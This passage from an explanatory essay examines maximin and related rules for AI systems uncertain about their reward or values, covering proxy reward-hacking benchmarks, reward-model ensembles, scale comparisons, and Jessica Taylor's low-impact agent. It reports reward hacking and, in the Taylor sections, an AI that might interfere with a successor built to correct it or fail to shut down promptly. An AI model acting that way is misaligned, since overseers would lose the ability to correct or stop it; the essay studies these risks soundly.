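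- **Traffic:** self-driving cars merge with human drivers. The proxy rewards speed, while the true reward uses commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** the agent sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy measures the cost to the patient, and the true reward measures the health risk.
- **Tomato:** the agent waters plants on a grid. The proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
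- **Language model:** the proxy is a small reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters plays the part of the true reward.

The main comparison was with ORPO. Both methods have to estimate how the frequencies of behaviour differ between the two policies, and in most tasks they do this with a neural network called a discriminator. The original ORPO code trains this network only lightly, so Liu and colleagues added a variant, ORPO*, that trains it as thoroughly as their own method does. The extra training took much longer in some tasks, raising the total time for Glucose from about 7 hours to 37.

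In the table below, true rewards are in each task's own units, and higher is better. Worst-case scores are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, and exclude behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

| Task and chosen r | True reward: reference | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
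| Pandemic, 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63.3 |
| Glucose, 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,300 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −8.79 | −1.71 |
| Tomato, 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model, 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

Max-Min earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five tasks. ORPO did so in four and fell below the reference policy in Pandemic. But Max-Min's protection against the worst case meant less true reward than ORPO in Traffic, Tomato and the language-model task. In Pandemic and Glucose, the gaps between Max-Min and ORPO* are smaller than the reported standard deviations, so Max-Min's improvement over the original ORPO in those two tasks probably comes more from the better-trained discriminator than from the maximin objective.

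Max-Min's advantage is much clearer in the worst-case scores, except in Tomato, where ORPO* did better, but every Max-Min score is below zero. The reference policy scores zero by construction, so an agent that solved the maximin problem exactly would have copied it instead. Liu and colleagues prove only that training approaches a point where small changes to the policy stop helping, which need not be the best policy overall. The guarantee therefore cannot explain why true reward rose. It rose because the true reward functions gave these policies much higher scores than the worst reward functions in the set did.

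Linear Max-Min did better by this standard. Under the worst weights on the proxy's features, it scored 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, compared with −0.06 and −1.11 for Max-Min. Its true reward in Pandemic, −9.90, was the highest of any method. When Liu and colleagues instead used the true reward's features, some of which the agent had not seen in training, its scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Against the unrestricted set, they fell to −11,900 and −682,000. Narrowing the plausible set helped a great deal, but it left the agent unprotected against rewards outside that set.

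Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels and calculated the average reward in Traffic and Pandemic. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. These results are better evidence of practical value than the worst-case scores, because maximin optimises only the minimum reward and does not directly optimise the average.

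### Who chooses r?

A designer rarely knows r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents at values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return. An engineer could choose r this way without seeing the true reward. ORPO's developers tuned their method using the true reward, which would not be available in practice.

The choice of r matters a great deal. In Traffic, Max-Min's true reward was −750 at an r of 0.3 and −733 at 0.4, but it dropped to −1,034 at 0.5, slightly below the reference policy. Across the four tasks without a language model, each tested at nine values of r, Max-Min beat the reference policy in only 13 of 36 cases. ORPO, with penalties calculated from the same values of r, did so in 15, although Liu and colleagues note that this method limited ORPO to a narrow range of penalties.

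The paper attributes the poor results at low r to excessive caution. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the most cautious policy would copy the reference policy and match its true reward. In Traffic at r = 0.1, Max-Min scored −1,428 on true reward and about −34,300 in the worst case, so training evidently failed to find a cautious policy.

Choosing r by worst-case return can also favour higher values unfairly, because Liu and colleagues calculated each return using the same r as in training, and a higher r makes the test easier for a policy that does well on the proxy. In Glucose they chose 0.9, where the worst-case score was −1.71. At 0.8 that score was −11.25, but the true reward was much better, at −33,300 compared with −48,200 at 0.9.

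They suggest two alternatives, neither of which they tested. If the designer can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, ordinary statistics will give an estimate of r with a confidence interval, and the agent could use the lower end of that interval. Otherwise, the agent could apply minimax regret to r itself, by looking for a policy whose worst-case return is never far below the best achievable at any value of r.

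### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

The correlation between two rewards depends only on the situations and actions the reference policy produces. A reward function can take any value elsewhere and still belong to the plausible set. A policy with even a small chance of doing something the reference policy never does therefore has no lower limit on its worst-case score.

Suppose the river AI's reference policy came from human managers who had repaired old works and built a few small dams, but never a large one. Their records would set no limit on how bad a large dam could be, so the AI would have to reject one however high its proxy reward. It would also have to reject a new fish ladder if no manager had ever tried one. This is the pot of gold problem again, and here it follows from the definition of the set.

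Liu and colleagues leave unseen behaviour out of the worst-case figures to avoid infinitely bad scores, and report its frequency separately. In Traffic, it made up about 0.04 per cent of ORPO's behaviour, and they detected none in Max-Min's. In Tomato, the rates were about 0.003 per cent for ORPO* and 0.001 per cent for Max-Min. Max-Min does better than ORPO* there only if unseen behaviour can score below about −13,500 standard deviations, which is hard to imagine in such a simple game. In Pandemic and Glucose, the discriminator found no unseen behaviour by any agent, but they suspect that it may have missed rare events.

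### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

Language-model developers can build a plausible set more simply by training several reward models, then score each answer by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies this idea to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. A model trained with DPO still implies a reward for each answer, based on how much more likely it makes the answer than a reference model does. The paper's method trains several such models, corrects each one's implied reward using data held out from its training, and uses the lowest result.

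Taking the lowest score helps when the reward models make different mistakes, because if one overrates an answer, another will probably score it lower. It doesn't help with a mistake they all share, and Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that nobody can detect such a mistake from the models' scores alone. Suppose every model gives long answers two extra points. The scores would be the same if long answers really were two points better, so low disagreement between the models doesn't prove that they are right.

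Afrin and Shihab mainly study averages, but their proof also applies to the minimum, since the minimum too depends only on the scores. They show that an external measure of quality is necessary unless one makes further assumptions about the errors. Inverse reward design and Liu and colleagues' guarantee are limited in the same way, because both need the true reward, or something close to it, to be in the plausible set. If Welfare, Consent and Nature all left out a downstream fishery, maximising the lowest of their three scores would do nothing to protect it.

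Liu and colleagues included an ensemble of five reward models in their language-model task, but they averaged the models' scores. This method reached a true reward of 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy and 16.32 for Max-Min. The result is weak evidence of how an ensemble using the minimum score would have performed, especially as the five models started from the same small pre-trained model and differed only in their random seeds.

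### Can cautious training make later training riskier?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that training a model cautiously on fixed data made its later learning from new rewards less safe, not safer as a developer might expect. They used DPO to train three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, with penalties of strength 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for departing from a reference model. They then trained each version on school-level mathematics problems, using rewards from three smaller models, and tracked how many answers were actually correct.

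Hacking was measured by dividing the proxy and true scores by their starting values, subtracting the true score from the proxy score, and adding up the positive gaps during training. The total was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest. Disagreement among the three reward models also rose with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

The evidence is thin, however. Three results will fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The gap was negative for most of the training, and their measure ignores negative values. The penalty strength also scaled another penalty in the second stage, for departing from the starting model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cautious early training.

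Their explanation is also weak. They argue that a strong penalty leaves the model with less varied answers, in a region where the reward models are unreliable. But the three versions had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, between 0.81 and 0.82. In the derivation in their appendix, entropy rises with the penalty, whereas their argument requires it to fall. The most cautious version's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions' answers.

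The experiment doesn't test maximin, because caution in the first stage meant staying close to a reference model, and in the second stage the language model maximised the average score of the three reward models, not the lowest. The result still bears on Liu and colleagues' method, because their worst-case formula also works by penalising departures from a reference policy. They trained each agent once against a fixed proxy, so their results don't show whether a maximin agent would stay safe if a developer later trained it on a different reward.

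## What must be fixed before the worst value model can be identified?

The robot in Lavaland needed a common reference point, because adding a constant to one sample's rewards could change which sample was worst. The river AI has the same problem. Suppose its designer adds 60 to every Nature score, so that the large dam gets 10, the small dam 55, repair 62 and doing nothing 60. The Nature scores keep the same order and the same gaps. But each option's lowest score is now 10 for the large dam, 20 for the small dam, 5 for repair and 0 for doing nothing, so maximin switches from repair to the small dam. Expected choiceworthiness rises by 1.2 for every option (0.02 × 60), so the large dam still ranks first on that measure.

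Any constant above 10 has this effect. A designer could also add so much to two of the models' scores that the third model gives the lowest score for every option. Maximin then picks the third model's favourite, which is the large dam for Welfare, the small dam for Consent and repair for Nature. A designer who can choose where each scale starts can therefore get any of these three results without changing what any model recommends.

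### Levels and units

To apply maximin, the AI needs level comparisons, which are judgements about whether one model's score for an option is higher or lower than another's. For example, it has to know that Nature's −50 for the large dam is below Consent's 10.

Expected choiceworthiness needs unit comparisons instead, which are judgements of how large a gain on one value model is relative to a gain on another. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that only differences between options, not absolute levels, have to be comparable. Getting the units wrong can still change the result. If the designer multiplies Nature's scores by more than about 22, the small dam overtakes the large one on expected choiceworthiness, and above about 255 repair comes first.

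Whether maximin is wrong to react to the extra 60 depends on what the 60 means, which can't be determined from the numbers alone. Nebel, who writes about measuring well-being, distinguishes real changes in well-being from changes in how people represent it. If the 60 is only a relabelling, like a switch from Celsius to kelvin, the AI's choice shouldn't depend on it. But if it means that the river will be in good condition whatever the AI does, Nature is no longer the model to worry about, and maximin is right to attend to the others.

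### Which changes of scale make a difference?

Economists faced this problem when they tried to rank social policies by their effects on different people. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that earlier work had considered only full comparability of people's welfare or none at all. His framework specifies what welfare numbers mean for each person (measurability) and between people (comparability). An invariance condition then requires the final ranking to stay the same under any change to the numbers that leaves their meaning the same.

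The table applies this test to three rules, with value models in place of people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) adapt Nash bargaining to moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Their version raises each model's gain over a disagreement point to the power of the credence in that model, then multiplies the results.

| Change to the scores | Maximin | Expected choiceworthiness | Nash bargaining |
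|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant to each model | Can change | Same | Same |
| Multiply each model by a different positive number | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Add one constant to all models, or multiply all by one positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Put all scores through one increasing function | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Put each model through its own increasing function | Can change | Can change | Can change |

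Nash bargaining picks the same option if the AI adds a constant to a value model's scores or multiplies them by a positive number, because the disagreement point changes with the scores. The constant cancels when the AI subtracts the disagreement point from each score, and the multiplier changes every option's product by the same factor.

The fourth row shows how maximin benefits from ignoring units. Suppose the designer counts any part of a score above 20 at a tenth of its value, in every model. Welfare's scores for the two dams fall from 100 and 60 to 28 and 24, and the small dam now beats the large one on expected choiceworthiness, by 21.9 to 19.6. Maximin still picks repair, because the change preserves the order of all twelve scores.

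d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that the available comparisons go a long way towards determining the rule. They start with three requirements: the ranking of some options must not depend on scores for other options, an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher, and swapping people's names must make no difference. If only gains are comparable, the one rule that fits is to add up the scores. If only levels are comparable, two further conditions lead to leximin. One says that people who are indifferent between all the options should not affect the result, and the other rules out always favouring the best-off.

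They add that someone might prefer leximin because comparing levels seems to require less information, but they think this advantage is illusory once comparisons are possible at all. Their proof also does not fully apply to value models. The requirement about names treats everyone as interchangeable, but Welfare, with a credence of 0.60, and Nature, with a credence of 0.02, are interchangeable only if we have already decided to ignore credences.

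Without level or unit comparisons, the only rule that meets the first two requirements is dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. This is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Nash bargaining avoids dictatorship by violating the first requirement, since its ranking of two options also depends on the scores at the disagreement point.

Giving the models a common starting point doesn't solve the problem if that point can move. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a rule that ignores separate changes of unit, and also ignores a constant added to everyone's scores, must ignore a different constant added to each person's scores too. The river table shows why. If the designer divides Nature's scores by 61, adds 1 to every model's scores, multiplies Nature's by 61, and subtracts 1 from every model's scores, Welfare and Consent return to their original scores, but Nature's scores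 are 60 higher. To block this, the designer has to tie zero to something definite, such as a particular outcome, so that nobody can add 1 to every score.

### Where should zero be?

A designer who wants to use maximin therefore has to choose a zero and a unit for each model. The next table shows how some common choices affect the river decision.

| Zero | Unit | Maximin | Expected choiceworthiness |
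|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | As in the river table | Repair | Large dam |
| Doing nothing | Equal variance | Repair | Large dam |
| Each model's worst option | Best option scores 1 | Small dam | Large dam |
| Each model's average score | Equal variance | Small dam | Large dam |
| Each model's best option | As in the river table | Small dam | Large dam |

When every model's scores run from 0 to 1, the small dam's lowest score is 0.60, from Welfare, and repair's is 0.10. When each model's scores have an average of zero and equal variance, the small dam is the only option that scores above average under all three models. The last row shows minimax regret, where the largest shortfalls are 52 for the large dam, 40 for the small one, 90 for repair and 100 for doing nothing. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) similarly compares maximising the worst outcome with maximising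 the worst gain over a baseline, and treats minimax regret as a gain measured against the best possible policy.

In the river example, maximin's choice depends on where zero is set but not on the units. Repair is the only option that scores above doing nothing under all three models, and multiplying a model's scores by a positive number can't turn a loss into a gain. Units start to matter once several options beat doing nothing under every model. Suppose a fish ladder scores 4, 4 and 8, and repair scores 10, 5 and 2. Maximin picks the ladder because its lowest score is 4 and repair's is 2. If the designer multiplies Nature's scores, the third in each list, by 5, repair's lowest score rises to 5 and maximin picks repair.

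The range from 0 to 1 depends heavily on which options are available, even though it looks fair. Draining the river, for example, would score 0 for Welfare, −180 for Consent and −1,000 for Nature. No model ranks it above any other option, yet adding it stretches the Consent and Nature scales so far that the large dam now scores about 0.95 on each. The large dam's lowest score is then higher than the small dam's 0.60, so maximin chooses the large dam.

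Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method which rescales within each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A as the options change. They prefer to fix the scale once, across all the options the decision-maker might face, though they accept that this is much harder to use. A fixed scale also lets a decision have higher stakes under one theory than under another, which rescaling for each decision would prevent.

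Sen objected that the 0-to-1 scale is no fairer than other symmetrical schemes, such as setting the worst option at 0 and making the scores add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some schemes give theories more equal influence. Their example is Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely, and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On a 0-to-1 scale, the lie is as bad under the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the second, so Sophie must tell the truth. Rescaling the theories to equal variance reduces the problem, because a theory that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so the rescaling shrinks that range.

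This argument concerns only units. Equal variance does not settle whether the models should share an average, a worst option or a status quo, and in the river example that choice decides between repair and the small dam. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that equal variance can also recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds plausible.

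### Could the comparisons be meaningless?

All these schemes produce numbers, but there may be no fact about which numbers are correct. Halving a population's average well-being to quadruple its size is wrong under average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average well-being, but refusing to do so is wrong under total utilitarianism, which judges it by the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask which theory implies the more serious mistake, and the answer is not obvious. They quote the philosopher John Broome, who thinks most theories cannot be compared in this way. Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) gives a counter-example to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules, and suggests that these rules fail because comparing value between theories is not meaningful.

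Economists had a similar dispute about comparing different people's utility. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) recounts how Lionel Robbins persuaded them in the 1930s that such comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. Welfare economists were left with the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the river example, this criterion shows only that repair is better than doing nothing. It cannot rank repair and the two dams against one another.

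Level comparisons look especially doubtful for value models. Most people would agree that a farmer who has lost his land is worse off than someone who has just had electricity installed, which is a comparison of levels. But a model's score measures the strength of the reasons for an option, and it is hard to see what would make the reasons for doing nothing stronger or weaker under Nature than under Welfare. Maximin may therefore need the kind of comparison that makes least sense between theories.

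The philosopher Christian Tarsney offers the sceptics a more modest reply. He argues that theories within certain classes share principles strong enough to support precise comparisons, even if no general method covers every pair. For example, two versions of Welfare that differ only in how they count future generations could share a scale based on the benefits to people alive now. This doesn't obviously help us compare Welfare with Nature, since they may share no such principle.

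Rough comparisons may sometimes be enough, in the spirit of Sen's partial comparability. To know that expected choiceworthiness favours the large dam, the designer of the river AI only needs to be confident that the right multiplier for Nature's unit is below 22. Maximin favours repair as long as any correction to Nature's zero is below 10. But a designer who thinks the comparisons are meaningless can't set even these limits, and has to defend the scale as a convention that serves some purpose.

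### An AI that acts only if no model expects to lose

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed such a convention for a low-impact AI, meaning one that changes the world as little as possible beyond what its designers would accept. Her agent has a set V of utility functions, at least one of which its designers believe to be correct. It chooses the policy π that solves:

maximise over π the minimum over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π]

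X is the outcome, and O is a set of observations that tells the AI which world it is in. Taylor shifts each utility function so that its expected value is zero if the AI shuts down immediately. Shutting down then has a worst case of zero, so the AI does something else only if no function in V gives that action a negative expected value. In the river example, it repairs the old works. It would refuse to build the small dam even if Welfare's score rose from 60 to 60 million, because Nature's expected score would still be 5 lower than if the AI shut down.

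Setting every model to zero at shutdown assumes that the status quo is equally good under all of them, which is almost certainly false. The present river might be a disaster under Nature but acceptable under Consent. The convention makes sense only as a limit on the AI's own contribution to what happens. Suppose the human managers are about to build the large dam. They will build it if the AI shuts down, so the large dam now scores zero under every model. Building the small dam instead would score −40 under Welfare, and repair would score −90, so the AI lets the large dam go ahead.

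Taylor includes O to stop the AI from trading off one possible world against another. Without it, the AI could favour one utility function in the actual world and compensate by favouring the other in a world that doesn't exist. Such a policy would raise the expected value of both functions but lower the actual value of one. But O also creates a danger, because the guarantee is relative to what the AI knows. If the designers know that a valley floods every spring and the AI doesn't, a plan that looks harmless to the AI may look disastrous to them.

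She doubts that anyone could write down everything the designers know, and worries that an AI with imperfect reasoning might be dangerous for the same reason. Even the status quo is hard to evaluate, since its value may depend on things like the chance that people will later build a better AI.

Commenters on the proposal raised two further problems. If V contains a mistaken utility function, the AI may foresee that people will discover the mistake and build a new AI without that function. It would then have a reason to prevent or alter the new AI. One reply was that the status quo already includes people building later AIs, so the first AI would not leave a later AI's values worse off than they would normally be. This reply works only if V contains the later AI's values.

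The other problem is that a utility function with consistently low scores could take up most of the AI's attention and resources. Setting every function to zero at shutdown prevents the crudest form of this, but some functions may be much harder to raise above zero than others. In the river example, Nature's score never gets above 2, so an AI with money to spare would spend it on the fish until Nature's score caught up.

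### Paralysis

Taylor recognised that her agent might be unable to do anything except shut down, for example if V contains both a utility function and its reverse. Suppose the designer adds a fourth value model to the river table, with Nature's scores reversed, so that the large dam scores 50, the small dam 5, repair −2 and doing nothing 0. Any option that scores above zero on one of the two opposed models now scores below zero on the other. The lowest scores for the four options become −50, −5, −2 and 0, so an agent using maximin does nothing.

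This result depends partly on where zero is set on each model's scale. If every model's scores run from 0 to 1, the small dam's lowest score is 0.13 and the lowest score of each of the other three options is 0, so the AI builds the small dam even when the reversed model is included.

Randomising is another way to partly avoid the problem. If the AI repairs the works with probability 5/7 and builds the small dam with probability 2/7, the expected value is exactly zero under both Nature and its reverse, 24 under Welfare and 9 under Consent. This lottery ties with doing nothing under maximin and ranks above it under leximin. Randomising no longer helps if V also contains the reverses of Welfare and Consent.

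An AI that infers values from behaviour could find it hard to exclude reversed models, even ones that nobody believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. A conservationist who protects the river may want to protect it and plan well, but the same behaviour fits someone who wants to destroy it and always chooses the worst means of doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the two explanations are about equally complex, so a preference for simple explanations will not rule out the second. The AI needs an assumption about how rational people are, which it cannot get from observation alone.

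Taylor also describes a less timid version of the agent that is intended to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction and shutdown. It has a main objective u and maximises ε × E[u] plus the lowest expected value in V, where ε is a small number. With Welfare as u and the original three models in V, the AI repairs the works if ε is below 0.14, and builds the small dam if ε is between 0.14 and about 1.1. This version can also overcome paralysis, because with reversed Nature included, the small dam scores higher than doing nothing once ε passes about 0.08.

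If people are less likely to press a shutdown button when u is correct, the agent should become more conservative after someone presses it. Taylor points out that this assumes the AI already treats the button as evidence against u, and that O doesn't make the evidence redundant. She also finds no guarantee that the agent would shut down at once. It might have lowered some of the values in V while pursuing u, and might try to raise them again after learning that u was wrong. A smaller ε limits the expected damage, but she doubts that designers could trust the AI to make these calculations when they just wanted it to stop.

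### How little can a policy guarantee?

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to an AI that knows nothing about the true reward. If every reward function and every kind of corruption of the reward signal is possible, any policy's worst-case regret (how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's) is at least half that of the worst policy.

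The proof pairs each reward function R, whose values lie between 0 and 1, with its reverse, 1 − R. Some form of corruption makes the two look identical to the agent, so it behaves the same way under both. The two rewards add up to 1 at each step, so over ten steps they add up to 10. A policy that earns 7 under R earns 3 under the reverse. If the best possible total is 10 under each, that policy's worst regret is 7. The best the agent can do is earn 5 under both, for a worst regret of 5, while the worst policy has a regret of 10.

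Armstrong and Mindermann argue that complete ignorance of the reward is equivalent to complete corruption of the signal, so the same limit applies. In their setting, the AI can predict everything a person will do and still can't rule out any reward function, because each one, paired with some planner, would produce the same behaviour.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example with two states, A and B. One possible reward function rewards only being in A, and the other only being in B. An agent minimises its worst-case regret by alternating between the states, which loses half the attainable reward under each function. Suppose the world stays in A if the agent does nothing. Taylor's agent would leave it there, because alternating would halve the reward under the first function. Staying in A has the highest possible regret if the second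 function is correct, but it is no worse than the status quo under either function.

### Separating harm from underperformance

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that much theoretical work on AI risk fails to distinguish catastrophe from falling short of the best possible result, which may still be an improvement on having no AI. It also rejects the worst possible result as a reference point, because that result describes a capable agent that sets out to do harm, while the usual worry is about an agent that does harm in pursuit of something else.

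They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it counts as harm. A robot that knocks over a vase has done harm in this sense, but hardly a catastrophe, so they also define orthogonal value, which is the expected value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this might be a world of random blocks where a player had spent years building a city. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if:

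V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The worked example is a grid with desirable and undesirable places, where orthogonal value is 0 and baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good state that people have already created and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that only preserved the present state would therefore do harm by preventing those improvements. An agent with an expected value of 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

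Like Taylor, Marklund and colleagues compare the world with the agent to one that carries on without it. But they average over the designer's uncertainty about the true reward, whereas Taylor takes the minimum. In the river example, if the baseline is doing nothing, the large dam's average of 62.8 is well above the baseline, so the dam isn't harmful by their definition, even though its score under Nature is −50.

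They don't propose this, but their two reference points could also supply the scale that maximin lacks. A designer could set each value model to 0 at its baseline and −1 at its orthogonal value, which fixes the zero and the unit. If Nature's orthogonal value were −200, for a river with nothing left of its present life, the large dam's −50 would become −0.25, a quarter of the way to catastrophe on Nature's scale. Reversed Nature could not be scaled this way, because the definition makes sense only when the baseline is better than the orthogonal value. Excluding it would remove one cause of paralysis, but the same condition would exclude any sincere moral theory that ranks the present world below a random one.

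## What happens to everyone except the worst-served?

Suppose the designer of the river AI has settled on a zero and a unit for every value model, and engineers then find a much better way to repair the old works. The existing method scores 10 under Welfare, 5 under Consent and 2 under Nature. The new one scores 1,000, 500 and 2. Maximin ranks the two methods as equal because the lowest score is 2 for both, even though the new method scores a hundred times as high under Welfare and Consent.

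Maximin is weakly monotone but not strictly monotone. A rule is weakly monotone if raising one of an option's scores, with everything else fixed, never lowers the option in the ranking. Maximin meets this condition because raising one number in a list cannot lower the smallest. A rule is strictly monotone if raising a score always makes the option better than it was. Maximin fails this stricter test because raising a score that isn't the lowest leaves the minimum unchanged.

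Economists make the same distinction between two versions of the Pareto criterion. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) defines both. Weak Pareto requires an option to rank higher if everyone is better off under it. Strong Pareto requires it to rank higher if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Maximin satisfies weak Pareto but violates strong Pareto, so the AI could toss a coin between the two methods of repair and would have no reason to look for the better one.

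### How leximin breaks the tie

Leximin removes this fault. The two methods' lowest scores tie at 2, so leximin compares their second-lowest scores and ranks the method with 500 above the one with 5. It always ranks one option above another if the first scores at least as high under every model and higher under some, so it satisfies strong Pareto.

In exchange, leximin gives up continuity, the requirement that very small changes in the scores should not abruptly reverse a ranking. If Nature's score for the new method were 1.99 instead of 2, leximin would prefer the old method. An AI that estimates its scores will seldom find two exactly equal, so leximin will usually choose the same option as maximin.

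Leximin has a stronger pedigree than this repair job suggests. Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that it is the only ranking that satisfies three axioms, which Bosmans and Ooghe restate:

- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person has which score.
- **Strong Pareto:** as above.
- **Hammond equity:** take two people, one worse off than the other. If a change raises the score of the worse-off person and lowers the score of the better-off one, without reversing their order or affecting anybody else, the result is at least as good as before.

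Bosmans and Ooghe show that replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto and continuity gives maximin instead. Both results depend mainly on Hammond equity, which puts no limit on how much the better-off person may lose for each point the worse-off person gains.

D'Aspremont and Gevers use comparisons of level to derive leximin without assuming any such axiom at the start. Suppose two people disagree about two options, one of them is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen, and everyone else is indifferent. A rule that only compares levels does not measure how large a loss is. They prove that, under their other conditions, such a rule must settle every conflict of this kind the same way, either always favouring the worse-off person or always favouring the better-off one. Leximin is the only rule left once the one that always favours the better-off is excluded.

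They call the axiom that favours the worse-off "extremist", and prove that, together with anonymity, strong Pareto and independence from other options, it leads to leximin even when the size of gains and losses is known. Anyone who accepts the axiom therefore cannot appeal to the size of a loss.

### From two models to a hundred

Hammond equity is easiest to accept when only two people are involved, but applying it repeatedly settles conflicts between one person and everybody else. The small dam scores 60 under Welfare, 20 under Consent and −5 under Nature. If we raise Nature's score to −1 and cut Welfare's to 10, Nature's score is still the lower of the two and Consent's is unchanged, so by Hammond equity the result is at least as good. We can then raise Nature's score to 2 and cut Consent's from 20 to 5 for the same reason. The scores are now 10, 5 and 2, the same as for repair, so repair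 is at least as good as the small dam, even though two of the three models favour the dam. With a million models on the other side, we could divide Nature's gain into a million small parts and trade each part for a loss under a different model.

Sen (1976) proves a general version of this result in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*. He finds it reasonable to prioritise the worse-off of two people when nobody can measure how much each would gain or lose. But he doubts this makes sense in a community of a billion, where one person's interests would override everyone else's.

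Leximin has the same problem as maximin. Under either rule, the AI would reject the new method of repair if it scored 1.99 under Nature, giving up 990 points under Welfare and 495 under Consent to avoid losing a hundredth of a point under Nature. Adding more value models does not help. If the designer adds a hundred under which the small dam scores 60 and repair scores 10, the lowest scores for the two options are still −5 and 2, so the AI still repairs the old works.

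Ignoring the hundred models has some merit, because they might all be slight variations on Welfare, and a rule that counted models would let a designer rig the result by listing more variations. Dividing Welfare's 0.60 credence among the variations prevents this, but maximin ignores credences, so its result is the same whether the hundred models give independent reasons for building the dam or all repeat one reason.

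*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses a political comparison to raise a worry about an AI that maximises the lowest utility any human assigns. Mature democracies give extra help to their least well-off citizens, but even the most progressive still help everyone else.

Although Hammond equity is an egalitarian axiom, some of the changes it supports increase inequality. In an example from Bosmans and Ooghe, four people start with 10, 100, 1,000 and 1,000. A change that gives the first person one more unit and takes 89 from the second leaves 11, 11, 1,000 and 1,000. Hammond equity supports this change, but inequality rises according to the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures. Bosmans and Ooghe avoid this problem with a weaker axiom, which covers only cases where one person is worst off and everybody else is equally well off. They show that it still leads to maximin.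 Barrett (2020) goes further and argues that there is no known way to defend maximin as a balance between equality and efficiency. He says the existing proofs are valid but become impossibility results if we add a formal property that any reasonable conception of equality must have.

A designer who can compare only levels, not units, cannot say that 990 points under Welfare matter more than 0.01 under Nature, so the objection is not available to them. Sen likewise argues that when leximin is applied to people, this criticism weakens as our notion of differences in welfare gets hazier. But he also thinks leximin is meant for conflicts of interest. Combining people's different judgements about the right policy is, he writes, "not a problem to which leximin can be sensibly addressed". Welfare, Consent and Nature are judgements of this kind, about what should happen to the river.

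### The egalitarian reply and the middle position

An egalitarian can answer that adding up gains has ugly consequences too. In a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, one person is suffering an hour of extremely painful electric shocks, and stopping them would make several million viewers miss 15 minutes of World Cup coverage. Scanlon thinks we should stop the shocks however many people are watching. A rule that adds up benefits implies that the shocks should continue if the audience is large enough.

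It is hard to agree with Scanlon without accepting maximin. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, consider someone who denies that tiny gains to many well-off people can ever justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. If this person also accepts replication invariance, which says that copying every member of a population the same number of times should not change the ranking, they must give full priority to the worst-off. They must then approve of a tiny gain to the worst-off, however many well-off people lose a great deal as a result.

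Prioritarianism is the best-known attempt to find a middle way. It gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, but the weight is always finite. With value models in place of people, the AI would choose the option a that maximises:

P(a) = Σ g(v(a))

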